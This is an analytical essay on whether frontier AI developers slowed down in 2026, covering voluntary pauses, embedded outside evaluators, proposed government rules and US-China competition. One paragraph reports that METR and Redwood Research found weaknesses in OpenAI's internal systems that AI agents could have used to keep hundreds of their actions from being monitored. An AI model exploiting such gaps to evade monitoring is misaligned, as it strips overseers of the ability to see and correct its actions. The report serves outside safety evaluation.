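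*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. They also had no equivalent of the race officials who wave the flag and penalize drivers who ignore it.

### What outsiders could check

The September essay contained one promise that outsiders could test. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment. This promise is better evidence about the companies than their endorsements of a slower pace, because letting critics look at internal systems can be embarrassing and praising a slower pace carries no such risk.

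Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept part of their September promise. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. That month, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AI agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The review was a pilot from earlier in 2026, so OpenAI may have agreed to it before the September promise. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

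Outsiders published unflattering findings, which suggests that their access was real. But thezvi argues that neither company has let evaluators see everything an employee could, partly to protect its intellectual property. Competition is therefore limiting the monitoring that would make it safer for rivals to slow down.

A delay in pretraining is especially hard to check. A company could miss its starting date for ordinary technical reasons and describe the delay as a precaution. Evaluators with enough access might be able to tell the difference, but the public can't.

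OpenAI has tried another way of making progress visible by publishing figures for how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, although competitors could learn from them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. If every leading developer published such figures and somebody trustworthy checked them, each could see roughly how advanced the others' models were. OpenAI wants to use the measure to set shared limits and require developers to prove their safeguards before passing each one.

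### Governments above the companies, and governments as rivals

None of these companies is a power, because a government could order it to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for rules that would bind them and their competitors. Amodei wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and governs the overall pace of development. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In terms of the first payoff table, both want someone to impose the fine on racers.

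Self-interest could also explain these requests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A rule that slows every developer equally also tends to keep today's leaders ahead.

The US government has taken only partial steps on AI safety. In February, Anthropic complained that policy had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had gained little traction at the federal level. By August, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. In September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluation, but it is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

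The main step between powers also came in September, when the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, it could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down. Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with continued limits on exports to China.

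It is harder to say whether China would slow down if the United States did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on the output of American models and adopt methods that American labs have already proved, so a slowdown in American labs would slow them too. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

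The pauses so far have been short compared with the American lead. Even if every American developer had stopped for 11 days while Chinese developers lost no time, the pause would have used up about 6% of a lead of six and a half months. A six-week stop would have used up about a fifth. Neither government has yet had to choose between restraint and keeping its position, which is the choice that the arguments about polarity address.

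### Whether the number of rivals explains any of this

Anthropic loosened its policy in February and delayed its next model in November. Its main rivals were much the same in both months, and the leading powers were the United States and China throughout, so the number of competitors can't explain why its conduct changed direction. But this comparison doesn't show what would happen if that number changed. With half as many developers, all of them might have been more careful in both months.

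The two decisions also conflict less than they seem to, because a company can drop a promise to pause and still pause. In February, Anthropic gave up an obligation to pause. In April it added a note that it might pause even when its commitments about competitors did not require it to, and in November it did so. The loss of the obligation matters most to Anthropic's rivals, who now have less reason to expect restraint from it and so less reason to risk restraint themselves.

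The timing of OpenAI's pauses matches incidents better than anything else. These incidents did stop OpenAI, though only for days or weeks at a time, whereas Tan expected that smaller disasters would not stop a race.

Competition itself may have encouraged some of the restraint. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but it has some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators. Copying can spread recklessness just as easily, as it did in the laboratory race. thezvi objects that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence sooner.

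Money could have been a reason for or against the delay. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion in the largest sale of its kind ever, and announced its delay 11 days later. A company about to sell shares wants to look both responsible and fast-growing, while one that has just raised that much can easily afford a six-week delay. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

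January 2027 should provide a better test of Anthropic's restraint. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by then is unsatisfactory, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it also plans to publish proposals on the pace of development that month. By then its rivals will have had six more weeks to get ahead. If Anthropic waits longer while they keep going, that will be stronger evidence of restraint than anything it did in 2026. If it starts on time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because its safeguards were ready or because the competition was too close, since Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress.
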